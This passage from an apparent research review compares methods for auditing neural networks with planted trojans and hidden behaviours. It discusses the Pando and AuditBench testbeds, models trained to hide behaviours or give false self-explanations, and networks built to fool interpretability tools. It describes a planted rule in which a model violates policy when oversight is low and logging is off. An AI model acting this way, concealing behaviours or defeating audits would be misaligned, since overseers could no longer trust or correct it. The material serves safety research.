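The same network contained four more trojans, whose triggers Casper and colleagues had kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which they invited others to find these triggers by any means. Competitors knew the target classes but had no list of possible triggers.

| Entry | Spoon (gives "lawn mower") | Carrot (gives "drum") | Chair (gives "coho salmon") | Potted plant (gives "punching bag") |
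|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |

The last two entries found all four triggers. Some wrong guesses, such as boxing gloves for the punching bag, show a common difficulty with synthesis, which also brings out features of the target class.

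TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2 both compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs uses CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to convert a word into a direction in the network's activations. It then uses the gradient to estimate the word's sensitivity, which is how much a small change along that direction would raise the score for the target class. Suppose "grass" has a sensitivity of 0.8 for "lawn mower" in both networks, while "spoon" has 0.5 in the trojaned network and 0 in the clean one. Ranking words by their sensitivity in the trojaned network would put "grass" first, but ranking them by the difference between the two networks puts "spoon" first.

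The clean network helps a lot, but an investigator may not have one. Developers who adapt an existing model usually still have the original, but nobody has a clean copy of a model that learned an error during its initial training.

A second part of the competition used the 12 original trojans and the eight-option survey. RFLA-Gen2 beat the record of 49 per cent. Together, the methods tested in 2023 and 2024 helped people find every patch and natural-feature trojan, but the style trojans remained hard to find. Casper and colleagues suggest that current techniques may be unable to expose such triggers, or that crowdworkers may be unable to recognise them.

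### When asking the model is enough

If a language model reveals its hidden behaviour when asked about it, a tool that examines its internals may appear to help when ordinary questions would have worked just as well. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder, and its benchmark controls for it by varying what the models say about themselves.

Each model makes a yes-or-no decision from ten fields. In one scenario, it decides whether to buy a car from facts such as its brand, colour and price. In the others, it chooses a film or judges whether to violate a safety policy. Zhong and colleagues generated a random decision tree for each model, using one to four of the fields, and trained the language model Gemma-2-2B to follow it. They kept only models that were right on more than 95 per cent of new examples. The training came in three versions:

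- Some models learned to give only the decision.
- Some learned to add a faithful explanation of the rule.
- Some learned to add a confident but false explanation, based on a rule with entirely different fields.

With 20 models for each combination of three scenarios, four tree depths and three versions, there are 720 models.

An investigating agent sees ten random inputs with the tested model's decisions, and may receive the output of one tool on the same inputs. GPT-5.1 uses this information to write a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of the tested model's decisions on those 90 inputs that are predicted correctly. An agent with no tool provides the black-box baseline.

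Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help:

best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I/2)

Here, I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's decision beyond the ten examples, any explanation and the new input. It is measured in nats, a unit like the bit. For an ideal investigator to gain 5 percentage points, for example, the tool must supply at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. An ideal investigator gains nothing from a tool that supplies no new information, but a real agent could still gain if the tool draws its attention to something already in the examples.

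### One planted rule

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the design with a rule about safety policy. The model receives a request during deployment, on turn 12 of a conversation, from an unauthorised user with a trust score of 22. The request has a complexity of 85 and a risk of 90. Oversight is low and logging is off. The model answers "yes" to a policy violation.

A faithful model explains that oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. A model trained to mislead says that the user is unauthorised, the complexity is above 80 and the trust score is below 50. Both explanations fit the input. Assume for simplicity that each rule gives "yes" only if all three of its conditions hold. The two rules then come apart when one field changes:

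| Change to the input | Answer under the true rule | Answer under the false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes |
| Oversight becomes high | no | yes |
| Logging is switched on | no | yes |
| User becomes authorised | yes | no |
| Conversation reaches turn 40 | yes | yes |

The agent has to work with ten random inputs, so it can't make these changes. A gradient method uses the model's internals to estimate their effect. It scores each word's influence on the choice between "yes" and "no", then adds up the scores for the words in each field. The oversight, logging and risk fields should therefore get high scores, regardless of the explanation the model outputs.

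The baseline is also limited because the tester can't choose the inputs. A tester who could choose them would need only 11 queries here to see which fields affect the answer, one for the original input and one for a change to each field. Zhong and colleagues leave such adaptive questioning to future work. Their results show how much a tool adds to a few random examples, and it may add less to well-chosen ones.

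An agent gets full marks for naming the three conditions, regardless of how the model computes its decisions. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that a trained model contains an explicit decision tree.

### Which tools helped

The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over all scenarios and tree depths. Only the agent that uses elicited explanations has access to the models' statements about themselves, which it obtains by starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because". For all other agents, the columns differ only in how the models were trained.

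| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (black-box baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Elicited explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE latents ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

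RelP, short for relevance patching, is a gradient method with a modified backward pass. The logit lens applies the model's last step to activations from earlier layers, to see which words those activations would produce.

When models explained themselves faithfully, asking them worked best. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient methods gained about 3 to 5 percentage points over the baseline, and the other internal tools gained almost nothing. Zhong and colleagues say the others stayed within about one point of the baseline, but circuit tracing was 1.7 points below it with no explanation and 2.3 points below it with faithful ones. Circuit tracing produced up to 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of output, which may have been hard for the agent to use.

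Another baseline makes the gain from the plain gradient less impressive. A simple program, written with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, took a majority vote among trees that fitted the ten examples. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent in the three columns, about as well as the agent with plain gradients. Without gradients, then, the agent had not used all the information in the examples, so its improvement with them may not have come entirely from inside the model. RelP beat the program by 2.6 and 3.1 points in the first two columns, but only by 0.2 in the third.

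Accuracy also understates how well RelP identified the right fields. Zhong and colleagues used F1 to compare the fields in each agent's rule with those in the true rule. On models without explanations, RelP raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent. Its gains in F1 and accuracy differed most for rules with four fields, where it raised F1 from 34.0 to 56.7 per cent but accuracy only from 57.2 to 60.8 per cent. A tree of this depth has 16 end points, so ten examples leave at least six unseen, and knowing which fields matter doesn't reveal what the model does in those cases.

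Zhong and colleagues then had the coding agent Claude Code spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigating agent. After 78 experiments, Claude Code had gained another 1 to 2 points over RelP, mostly within the margin of error, and had found no new source of information inside the models.

### Reading the decision or the topic

To explain the results, Zhong and colleagues asked what makes each tool's scores go up or down. A tool could give "brand" a high score because the rule uses the brand, or only because the input is about cars. Testing many models with different rules separates these possibilities.

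Suppose the rule in model 1 uses only the brand, and the rule in model 2 uses only the colour. Two tools give these scores:

| Tool | Model 1, brand | Model 1, colour | Model 2, brand | Model 2, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

For tool A, brand and colour both average 0.5, so the field's name explains none of the variation. Whether the rule uses the field explains all of it. For tool B, the field's name explains all of the variation. Tool B would look right to someone who tested only model 1.

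Zhong and colleagues did this calculation for the five fields with two possible values, such as brand and colour, in 80 models that decide on cars. They measured how much of the variance the field's name explained, then how much more its value explained, and then how much more whether the rule uses the field explained.

| Method | Name of the field | Value of the field | Whether the rule uses it |
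|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| SAE latents ranked by rarity | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| SAE latents ranked by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

More than half of the variation in RelP's scores reflects the planted rule. The logit lens's scores, like tool B's, mostly reflect which field is being scored. The scores from SAE latents ranked by gradient reflect none of the three.

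The calculation somewhat favours gradients, because they score each field directly. For the logit lens, Zhong and colleagues used the score it gave the field's name as a word, and for most SAE methods they added up latents whose descriptions mention the field. These scores are likely to depend on the topic. But the accuracy results, which don't rely on converting outputs into field scores, also show little benefit from these tools.

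The SAEs may also have done poorly because they came from a public collection made for Gemma before the rules were planted. Their latents may represent brands and colours well but miss what the new training changed. SAEs trained on the altered models might do better, so the result is stronger evidence against using ready-made SAEs in this way than against SAEs in general.

### AuditBench

Pando's rules are artificial, and the investigator always knows that a yes-or-no rule exists. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses planted behaviours that are closer to what people worry about in real models, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. They combined each way with each of two kinds of further training that taught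 the models not to confess, producing 56 models.

The investigator is an agent based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the target and usually has one additional tool. At the end, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if a second language model judges any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 set-ups, including chat alone, with 16 runs for each model. The table shows success rates for the set-ups with published overall averages.

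| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

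The best three tools don't use the model's internals. They have another language model write up to 100 varied prompts at once and return all the replies. Among the tools that do use internals, SAEs and the logit lens helped little, but activation oracles and steering each did better than chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Steering adds a direction to the activations, in this case one that makes the model more likely to confess. The results depended heavily on how the developers had planted the behaviour.

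These comparisons don't give each tool the same number of replies from the target. Zhong and colleagues criticise benchmarks like AuditBench for not limiting how much an investigator can question the model, because the investigator may then find the answer without any internal tool. AuditBench limits how much the investigator writes but doesn't count the output of tools, so a tool that returns 100 replies provides far more evidence than a few turns of chat. That is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that a single reply is more informative than a reading of the activations.

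The internal tools were also limited by their inputs, since the SAEs, the logit lens and the activation oracles used activations from 50 general questions that the researchers had chosen in advance. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. If none of the questions comes from such a person, the activations may contain no trace of the behaviour. None of the internal tools helped with it. Another tool had the models write user messages themselves, and they often invented users from Anthropic. Agents with the automatic version of this tool found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

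### Good evidence, poor use

A tool can produce useful evidence that the investigator fails to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To assess the evidence separately from the investigator's use of it, they tested each tool's output without an investigation. In one test, they gave the output to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked for ten immediate guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, a language model that knew the behaviour judged whether each piece of output pointed to it. The second test is generous to the tools because a vague clue is much easier to recognise when the answer is known.

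Agents often didn't use the tools they had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never tried it. The version of this tool with automatic prompts reliably exposed certain behaviours, but agents with the basic version found them in only about 15 per cent of runs.

Other tools sometimes misled agents. Agents with Petri's summaries found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents using chat alone. But they found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for agents using chat alone, because they relied on the summaries instead of exploring for themselves. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and agents wasted time investigating them.

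In some cases, the agent saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model wrote programs that only listed the test answers. The SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. The SAE was more useful for a model that expressed scepticism about AI laws. The SAE's latents for regulation and criticism of government led agents to ask about AI policy, and they found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1.

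A low score on AuditBench can therefore mean that the tool provides little useful information or that the agent used it badly. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. The combined score is the relevant one for choosing a tool for an existing agent, but it is a poor measure of how much information the tool extracts.

### Checking that the behaviour is there

If a model doesn't show its planted behaviour, investigators can't be blamed for missing it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour, and every model showed it more strongly than the original Llama. This shows that the training had an effect, but it doesn't set a minimum for how often the behaviour appears.

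Training can also add behaviours that nobody intended. Some of the original AuditBench models continued past the end of their replies and invented the user's next message. The worst model did this in 66.3 per cent of its replies to a set of test prompts. The cause was a mistake in the training data for one of the two methods that taught models not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

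Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied a stricter check before using AuditBench models to test their own method. They examined smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B, covering 13 of the 14 behaviours, and registered two requirements in advance:

- The model must show the behaviour in more than 50 per cent of replies to prompts meant to trigger it.
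- Its rate must exceed that of the original Qwen3-14B by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval.

Only 7 of the 13 models passed. Each of the 6 that failed was meant to have a different behaviour: flattering users, going along with users' mistakes, promoting itself, favouring Russia, putting exploitable flaws in reward functions, or hiding messages about AI welfare in synthetic data.

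A model can fail the check and still have the behaviour. One that shows the behaviour in 45 per cent of replies would fail even if the original model never showed it, and one that shows it in 80 per cent would fail if the original showed it in 65 per cent. Kane and colleagues also judged single replies, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues used short conversations, which may bring out some behaviours better. The result doesn't apply directly to the Llama models in AuditBench's main comparison, although those models were trained on the same data.

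With the new method, Kane and colleagues trained each model on examples related to its hidden behaviour while allowing only a small part of the trainable weights to change. All seven models learned the examples more readily than the original Qwen3-14B when 10 to 20 per cent of those weights could change. Because of the check, this result applies only to models with a strong planted behaviour. Part of the difference may also come from the models' earlier training in general, which the original Qwen3-14B had not received. In a separate experiment with five other behaviours, the researchers used better controls, trained on similar prompts but with harmless answers, and the method still distinguished the models with hidden behaviours.

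Investigators can find a behaviour even if it falls below the 50 per cent threshold. The chair trojan in the image classifier worked on only 17.6 per cent of images, yet four of the five entries found it. But those competitors knew which class to examine, while an AuditBench investigator has to guess both the behaviour and the situation that triggers it. Reporting scores separately for models that meet such a threshold and models that don't would show how many misses come from behaviours being planted too weakly.

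## Networks built to mislead interpretability tools

In the testbeds described so far, the right answer is known and researchers check whether a method finds it. Researchers can also build a network that behaves normally but makes a tool give a wrong answer. Pando's developers did this by training models to give false verbal explanations of themselves. The networks described below are built to mislead tools that analyse the network itself.

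A single network built to mislead an interpretability tool shows that the tool isn't reliable for every network, but it doesn't show that ordinary training ever produces such a network. This counterexample alone is a serious problem for a regulator who receives a model from a company with something to hide. Researchers who trained their own network can use it mainly to identify an assumption behind the tool and then check whether that assumption holds in ordinary networks.

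### Feature visualizations of the wrong feature

Feature visualization uses the same kind of image synthesis as the trojan tests. It starts from random noise and synthesizes an image to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. People read the finished image as a picture of what the unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) exploited the fact that these images look nothing like photographs at any stage of the process. They added a circuit to an image classifier, Inception-V1, that distinguishes synthetic images from photographs. A unit for feathers still responds to feathers in photographs, but it responds to something else when the input is synthetic, so its visualization can show a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. Falsifying every visualization in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

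A second method needs no such detector, because synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added units that output zero at the activation levels photographs produce. This made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of another classifier, ResNet-50, nearly identical without changing its accuracy.

Both methods break the assumption that a network processes synthetic images in the same way as photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this assumption on an unmodified Inception-V1. They chose visualizations of the last layer's units, since each of those units is known to stand for one class. They then compared the activations in every layer for three kinds of pair and calculated

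score = (V − D) ÷ (S − D)

Here, V is the similarity between a visualization and photographs of the same class, D is the similarity between photographs of different classes, and S is the similarity between photographs of the same class. If S is 0.6 and V and D are both 0.4, the score is 0, so a "cat" visualization resembles cat photographs no more than aeroplane photographs do.

The score was roughly 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, but the result doesn't establish this. Photographs of different classes share textures, lighting and backgrounds that a synthetic image lacks, so V could be low even if the visualization activates the few units that matter for cats. The score covers the whole layer and can't separate those units from the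 rest. The result does show that the assumption needs evidence, which is missing for most layers of this network.

### What a maximum can reveal about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what feature visualization can guarantee. They treat a unit as a function that gives every image an activation between 0 and 1. An idealized visualization shows the user the images with the highest and lowest activations, and those two values. The user must then predict the unit's activation for any other image.

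Without any other knowledge, the user can always guess the midpoint, which is wrong by at most half the range:

largest error ≤ (maximum − minimum) ÷ 2

By the first theorem, no way of interpreting the visualization can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows that the function is a neural network trained in the standard way. For every such function, there is another with exactly the same visualization for which the prediction is off by at least this much. By the second theorem, the user can't even reliably tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

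Two very simple functions of two pixels, each between 0 and 1, illustrate the problem:

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The functions f and g both have their minimum of 0 when both pixels are 0 and their maximum of 1 when both are 1, so their visualizations are identical. But for an image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. If there were only one pixel, the two extremes would determine the line. Geirhos and colleagues found guarantees for all three kinds of prediction only in that case and for constant functions. If the user knows a low enough limit on how steeply the function can change, the visualization can at least show which extreme an activation is closer to.

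The theorems concern worst-case guarantees for a user who sees only the extremes, so they don't imply that visualizations are usually uninformative. In the trojan tests by Casper and colleagues, the best synthetic images helped people identify the right trigger far more often than they would have by guessing. But a method can help on average and still be unsafe to rely on for any particular unit.

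### From single units to visual circuits

One remedy is to check a visualization against the training photographs that most strongly activate the unit. Earlier attacks had changed either the synthetic image or these photographs. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, changed both at once. They retrained existing classifiers to preserve their outputs while making every unit in a layer respond very strongly to images close to a few chosen targets. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, most units in the altered layer ended up sharing the same top photographs and having similar synthetic images. The units' overall ranking of images changed much less, at least in one of the two layers tested, which suggests that their function was mostly unchanged.

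Nanfack and colleagues then examined visual circuits, the small sets of image filters that reproduce one unit's activation. An automatic method finds them by scoring each filter's importance and discarding those with low scores. These circuits were fairly robust to the first attack, but that attack had a different target. The researchers then designed a second attack that targets the importance scores directly, and it succeeded.

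The altered circuits are less clearly wrong. Geirhos and colleagues knew what the feather unit did in the network with the doughnut because they had left the unit's response to photographs intact. Retraining, however, changes weights throughout a network. If it moves part of a computation to other filters, a method that reports those filters is correct. The attack does refute the assumption that two networks with the same architecture and nearly the same outputs must have the same circuits.

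### Earlier attacks on attribution methods

Similar work on saliency maps came first. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some popular methods gave similar maps whether or not the network had been trained, so a plausible map does not necessarily reflect what the network has learned. Nanfack and colleagues cite later studies that manipulated attributions by altering the input or the model, including some that made unfair models look fair. These studies undermined the assumption that the same behaviour implies the same explanation.

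Like feature visualization, LIME and SHAP depend on a model treating artificial inputs like real ones. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's ethnicity for real applications but switches to income whenever the combination of fields looks artificial. LIME and SHAP test the model largely on altered applications, so they would attribute its decisions to income.

### Swapping a direction that the network does not use

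Misleading results can also arise when nobody has tampered with the network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied interchange interventions that replace an activation along only one direction. They start with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal to the output. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose x = 1 is the base and x = 5 is the source, and we swap the activation along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two inputs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, and the swap splits this difference equally between the two units, adding 2 to each. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output,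 although the swap did not change h₃.

The direction works because it combines a unit that differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output with a unit that affects the output but normally stays constant. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the sentence about Mary and John. They used DAS, the supervised search from RAVEL and MIB, to look for a direction that carries the order of the two names. One search covered an MLP layer between the heads that send this signal and the heads that use it. According to Wang and colleagues, this layer contributes little to the task. Another search covered the residual stream just after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that later components can't read, which for the residual stream meant the part that the three main name-copying heads can't read. The table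 shows how far each swap reduced the model's margin in favour of the right name, and how often the answer changed.

| What the swap replaces | Fall in the margin | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

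Unlike the direction in the residual stream, the direction in the MLP layer gets most of its effect from a part that can't influence the output by itself.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate. The layer they studied turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on the output, and some direction among them is likely to differ between the two kinds of sentence. Their best evidence is that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which haven't been trained to carry the order of names.

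They also found directions in a larger model, GPT2-XL, that can be used to change its answer about where the Eiffel Tower is from Paris to Rome. They showed that a standard way of editing facts in a model's weights has nearly the same effect as a closely related intervention, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS, and they regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that the test for illusions would also count h₃ as one, although h₃ is the one unit that clearly carries the signal. Part of the h₃ direction lies in the space of changes that don't affect the output, since raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves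 the output the same. When they remove that part, the output is only 1.8 instead of 5.

Their figure depends on a detail. Removing part of a direction makes it shorter, and they use it at the shorter length. Makelov and colleagues define their swaps for directions of length 1, and restoring that length changes the result:

| Direction | Whole direction | Unread part removed | Unread part removed, length restored |
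|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Wu and colleagues state that restoring the length would make the faithful direction look even worse, but the calculation shows that it looks better. Their broader point still holds, because both directions now pass and the test still doesn't distinguish them. This network's output depends on only one direction, so every direction is reduced to the same one. GPT-2's MLP layer has up to 768 such directions, and the test does give different results there.

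Wu and colleagues also interpret the GPT-2 result differently, as a failure to find anything, because the swap in the MLP layer changed only 4 per cent of answers. They add that a fall in the margin can be meaningless, since a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the margin by about 50 per cent. But GPT-2's average margin is 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. Reducing that margin by 46.7 per cent lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, a substantial effect for one direction in one layer.

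Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may have been fitted only to return the source's answer. The GPT-2 directions were tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation. The MLP layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and a swap along one direction would separate them. They consider this unlikely because the weights are random and it would have to happen in many layers. In either case, a successful swap along a learned direction does not show that the network normally uses that direction.

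### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

DAS uses a linear map to translate between activations and the variables of an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, some map can align any network with any algorithm. The theorem assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, every layer keeps different inputs distinct, suitable activations in each layer can produce any output, the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps, and the network solves the task.

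An untrained language model doesn't meet the last condition, so the theorem doesn't cover the most striking result, which comes from experiments. The researchers used language models from the Pythia family and an algorithm whose single variable records whether the sentence repeats the first or the second name. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy on new sentences was 100 per cent for models with random weights, at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. The map could also align the algorithm, though less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

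A random network can support such a fit because it still produces different activations for different sentences. A flexible map can identify the repeated name from these activations, then compute new ones that make the later layers output the desired name. The map therefore performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Partly random sparse autoencoders raised a similar doubt because they scored nearly as well as trained ones on several metrics.

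In practice, flexible maps did not fit every algorithm. On a task that compares two pairs of inputs, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs, probably because the map was too small. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that training can find it from limited data.

Linear maps are safer but can still mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman and has no outgoing connections. If a direction combined this neuron with one that controls verb number, an experimenter could switch "is" to "are" by swapping in the direction's value from a sentence about a woman. Gender would then seem to determine the verb's number. This differs from the illusion in GPT-2 because the direction for verb number is active in normal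 use, and the map connects two unrelated concepts. Sutter and colleagues report that DAS, using linear maps slightly more flexible than the usual rotations, found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

### Defences and how well they have held up

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and combining it with real images. That combination fails if someone has manipulated the model with Nanfack and colleagues' first attack. The comparison of internal paths can expose a problem, but passing it doesn't prove that a visualization is reliable. Geirhos and colleagues also explored making networks more linear, but by their own theorems, even a fully linear unit doesn't guarantee a reliable visualization if it has more than one input.

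Makelov and colleagues recommend swapping along directions in the residual stream, which all information at a word position must pass through, and looking for evidence beyond the change in output. When they tested this advice on GPT-2, they found a direction close to the one that most affects the name-copying heads' attention (cosine similarity 0.78). The heads known to send the signal also write to the direction they found. Removing the unread part is less likely to expose a parasite feature in a real model, because the direction that records gender may have some effect of its own there.

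Allowing only linear maps helped in the Pythia experiments, where a linear map fit almost perfectly only as the model learned the task. This restriction could miss causal variables that are stored non-linearly, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found one in a pretrained language model.

A simpler safeguard is to check first that the unaltered network gives the same answers as the proposed algorithm. This rules out the random Pythia models. It also rules out the imagined link between gender and verb number, because the model would still continue "The woman next to the counter" with "is". The check can't detect a network that gives the right answers by a different algorithm, which is the case the theorem on flexible maps covers.

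## Do results on testbeds carry over to ordinary models?

Makers of simple testbeds tend to argue that a method that fails on an easy system with a known answer will also fail on a hard system without one. Yang and Kim made this argument for objects pasted onto scenes, Thurnherr and Scheurer for compiled transformers, and Gupta and colleagues for InterpBench. If the argument holds, simple testbeds can at least rule methods out. For testbeds with planted behaviours, it is unclear whether the planting makes the behaviour unusually easy or hard to find.

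### When failing an easy test counts

Some invented numbers show what the argument requires. Suppose that half of all new methods work on ordinary models. Because the testbed is easy, 95 per cent of these pass it, but so do 60 per cent of the methods that don't work on ordinary models. Then

share of passing methods that work = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61 per cent

share of failing methods that work = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 11 per cent

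Passing the test hardly changes the odds that a method works on ordinary models, while failing is strong evidence that it doesn't. Suppose the testbed also has an oddity that breaks 30 per cent of methods, regardless of how good they are. Passing is still as strong evidence as before, but 33.5 per cent of the methods that work on ordinary models now fail, as do 58 per cent of those that don't. As a result, 37 per cent of the methods that fail would have worked on ordinary models.

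The argument therefore holds only if the testbed is easier in every respect that affects the method. InterpBench may not meet this condition for edge attribution patching (EAP), because its training may have left the gradients that EAP relies on too small to be informative. EAP's poor result on InterpBench did not predict its result in MIB, where it finished near the top on ordinary language models. However, MIB's score doesn't show whether EAP found the right edges in those models.

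Researchers could settle the question for InterpBench by saving copies of the same network at several stages of training, with different levels of confidence in its answers, and running both EAP and ACDC on each copy. If EAP's score fell as the gradients shrank while ACDC's stayed the same, the training would be the cause of the drop.

The failures of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on synthetic activations are harder to dismiss, because the data fits the method's assumptions and SynthSAEBench reproduced several patterns seen when SAEs are applied to language models.

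### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Developers usually plant a behaviour in a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further. This fine-tuning is often narrow, meaning that every example relates to the planted behaviour. *Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) explains why this may produce unusual models. Narrow training places no direct limits on what the model does outside the examples. It may also make the topic of the examples prominent in contexts where it is irrelevant, and what the model learns may not hold when the context changes.

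Slocum implanted false facts in models to test auditing methods. The models mentioned the facts in conversations only loosely related to them, which made the test too easy. Slocum's colleagues then used the logit lens and found words related to the facts in the activations before anyone had asked about them.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this observation into a systematic test. They studied 33 altered models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned harmful advice that also made them behave badly more generally, six were hiding a secret word, and one had acquired a love of cats from training on lists of numbers. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first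 five tokens:

δ = average over texts of (altered model's activation − original's activation)

Averaging tends to cancel out changes that depend on the text and keep a change that occurs on every text. The researchers then converted δ into words with Patchscope, which inserts an activation into a short prompt and records which words the model predicts. They also added a multiple of δ to the altered model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, Patchscope returned words such as "culinary", and with the multiple of δ added, the model answered a request for a joke with a cake recipe.

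An agent based on GPT-5 identified the general topic of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models when it had these results and could send five prompts. Without the results, it did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. The advantage was proportionally larger for specific details, where the agent reached one of the top two of five grades for 30 per cent of the models with the results and 1 per cent without them.

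Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant push towards baking words improves the model's predictions on all of them. To test this, they removed the push by replacing the altered model's activation h along δ with the original model's value. With u as the direction of δ at length 1,

new h = h − (u · h)u + (u · h_original)u

For example, if u = (1, 0), h = (3, 1) and h_original = (1, 0), the new activation is (1, 1). Changing activations this way made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse for all three models tested. It improved predictions on ordinary web text for two of them, as we would expect from overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much overall that the result on web text was inconclusive.

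Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. A tool can therefore succeed on a narrowly trained model by detecting a topic that affects every activation, but an ordinary model may have nothing comparable to detect.

### The same behaviour planted in different ways

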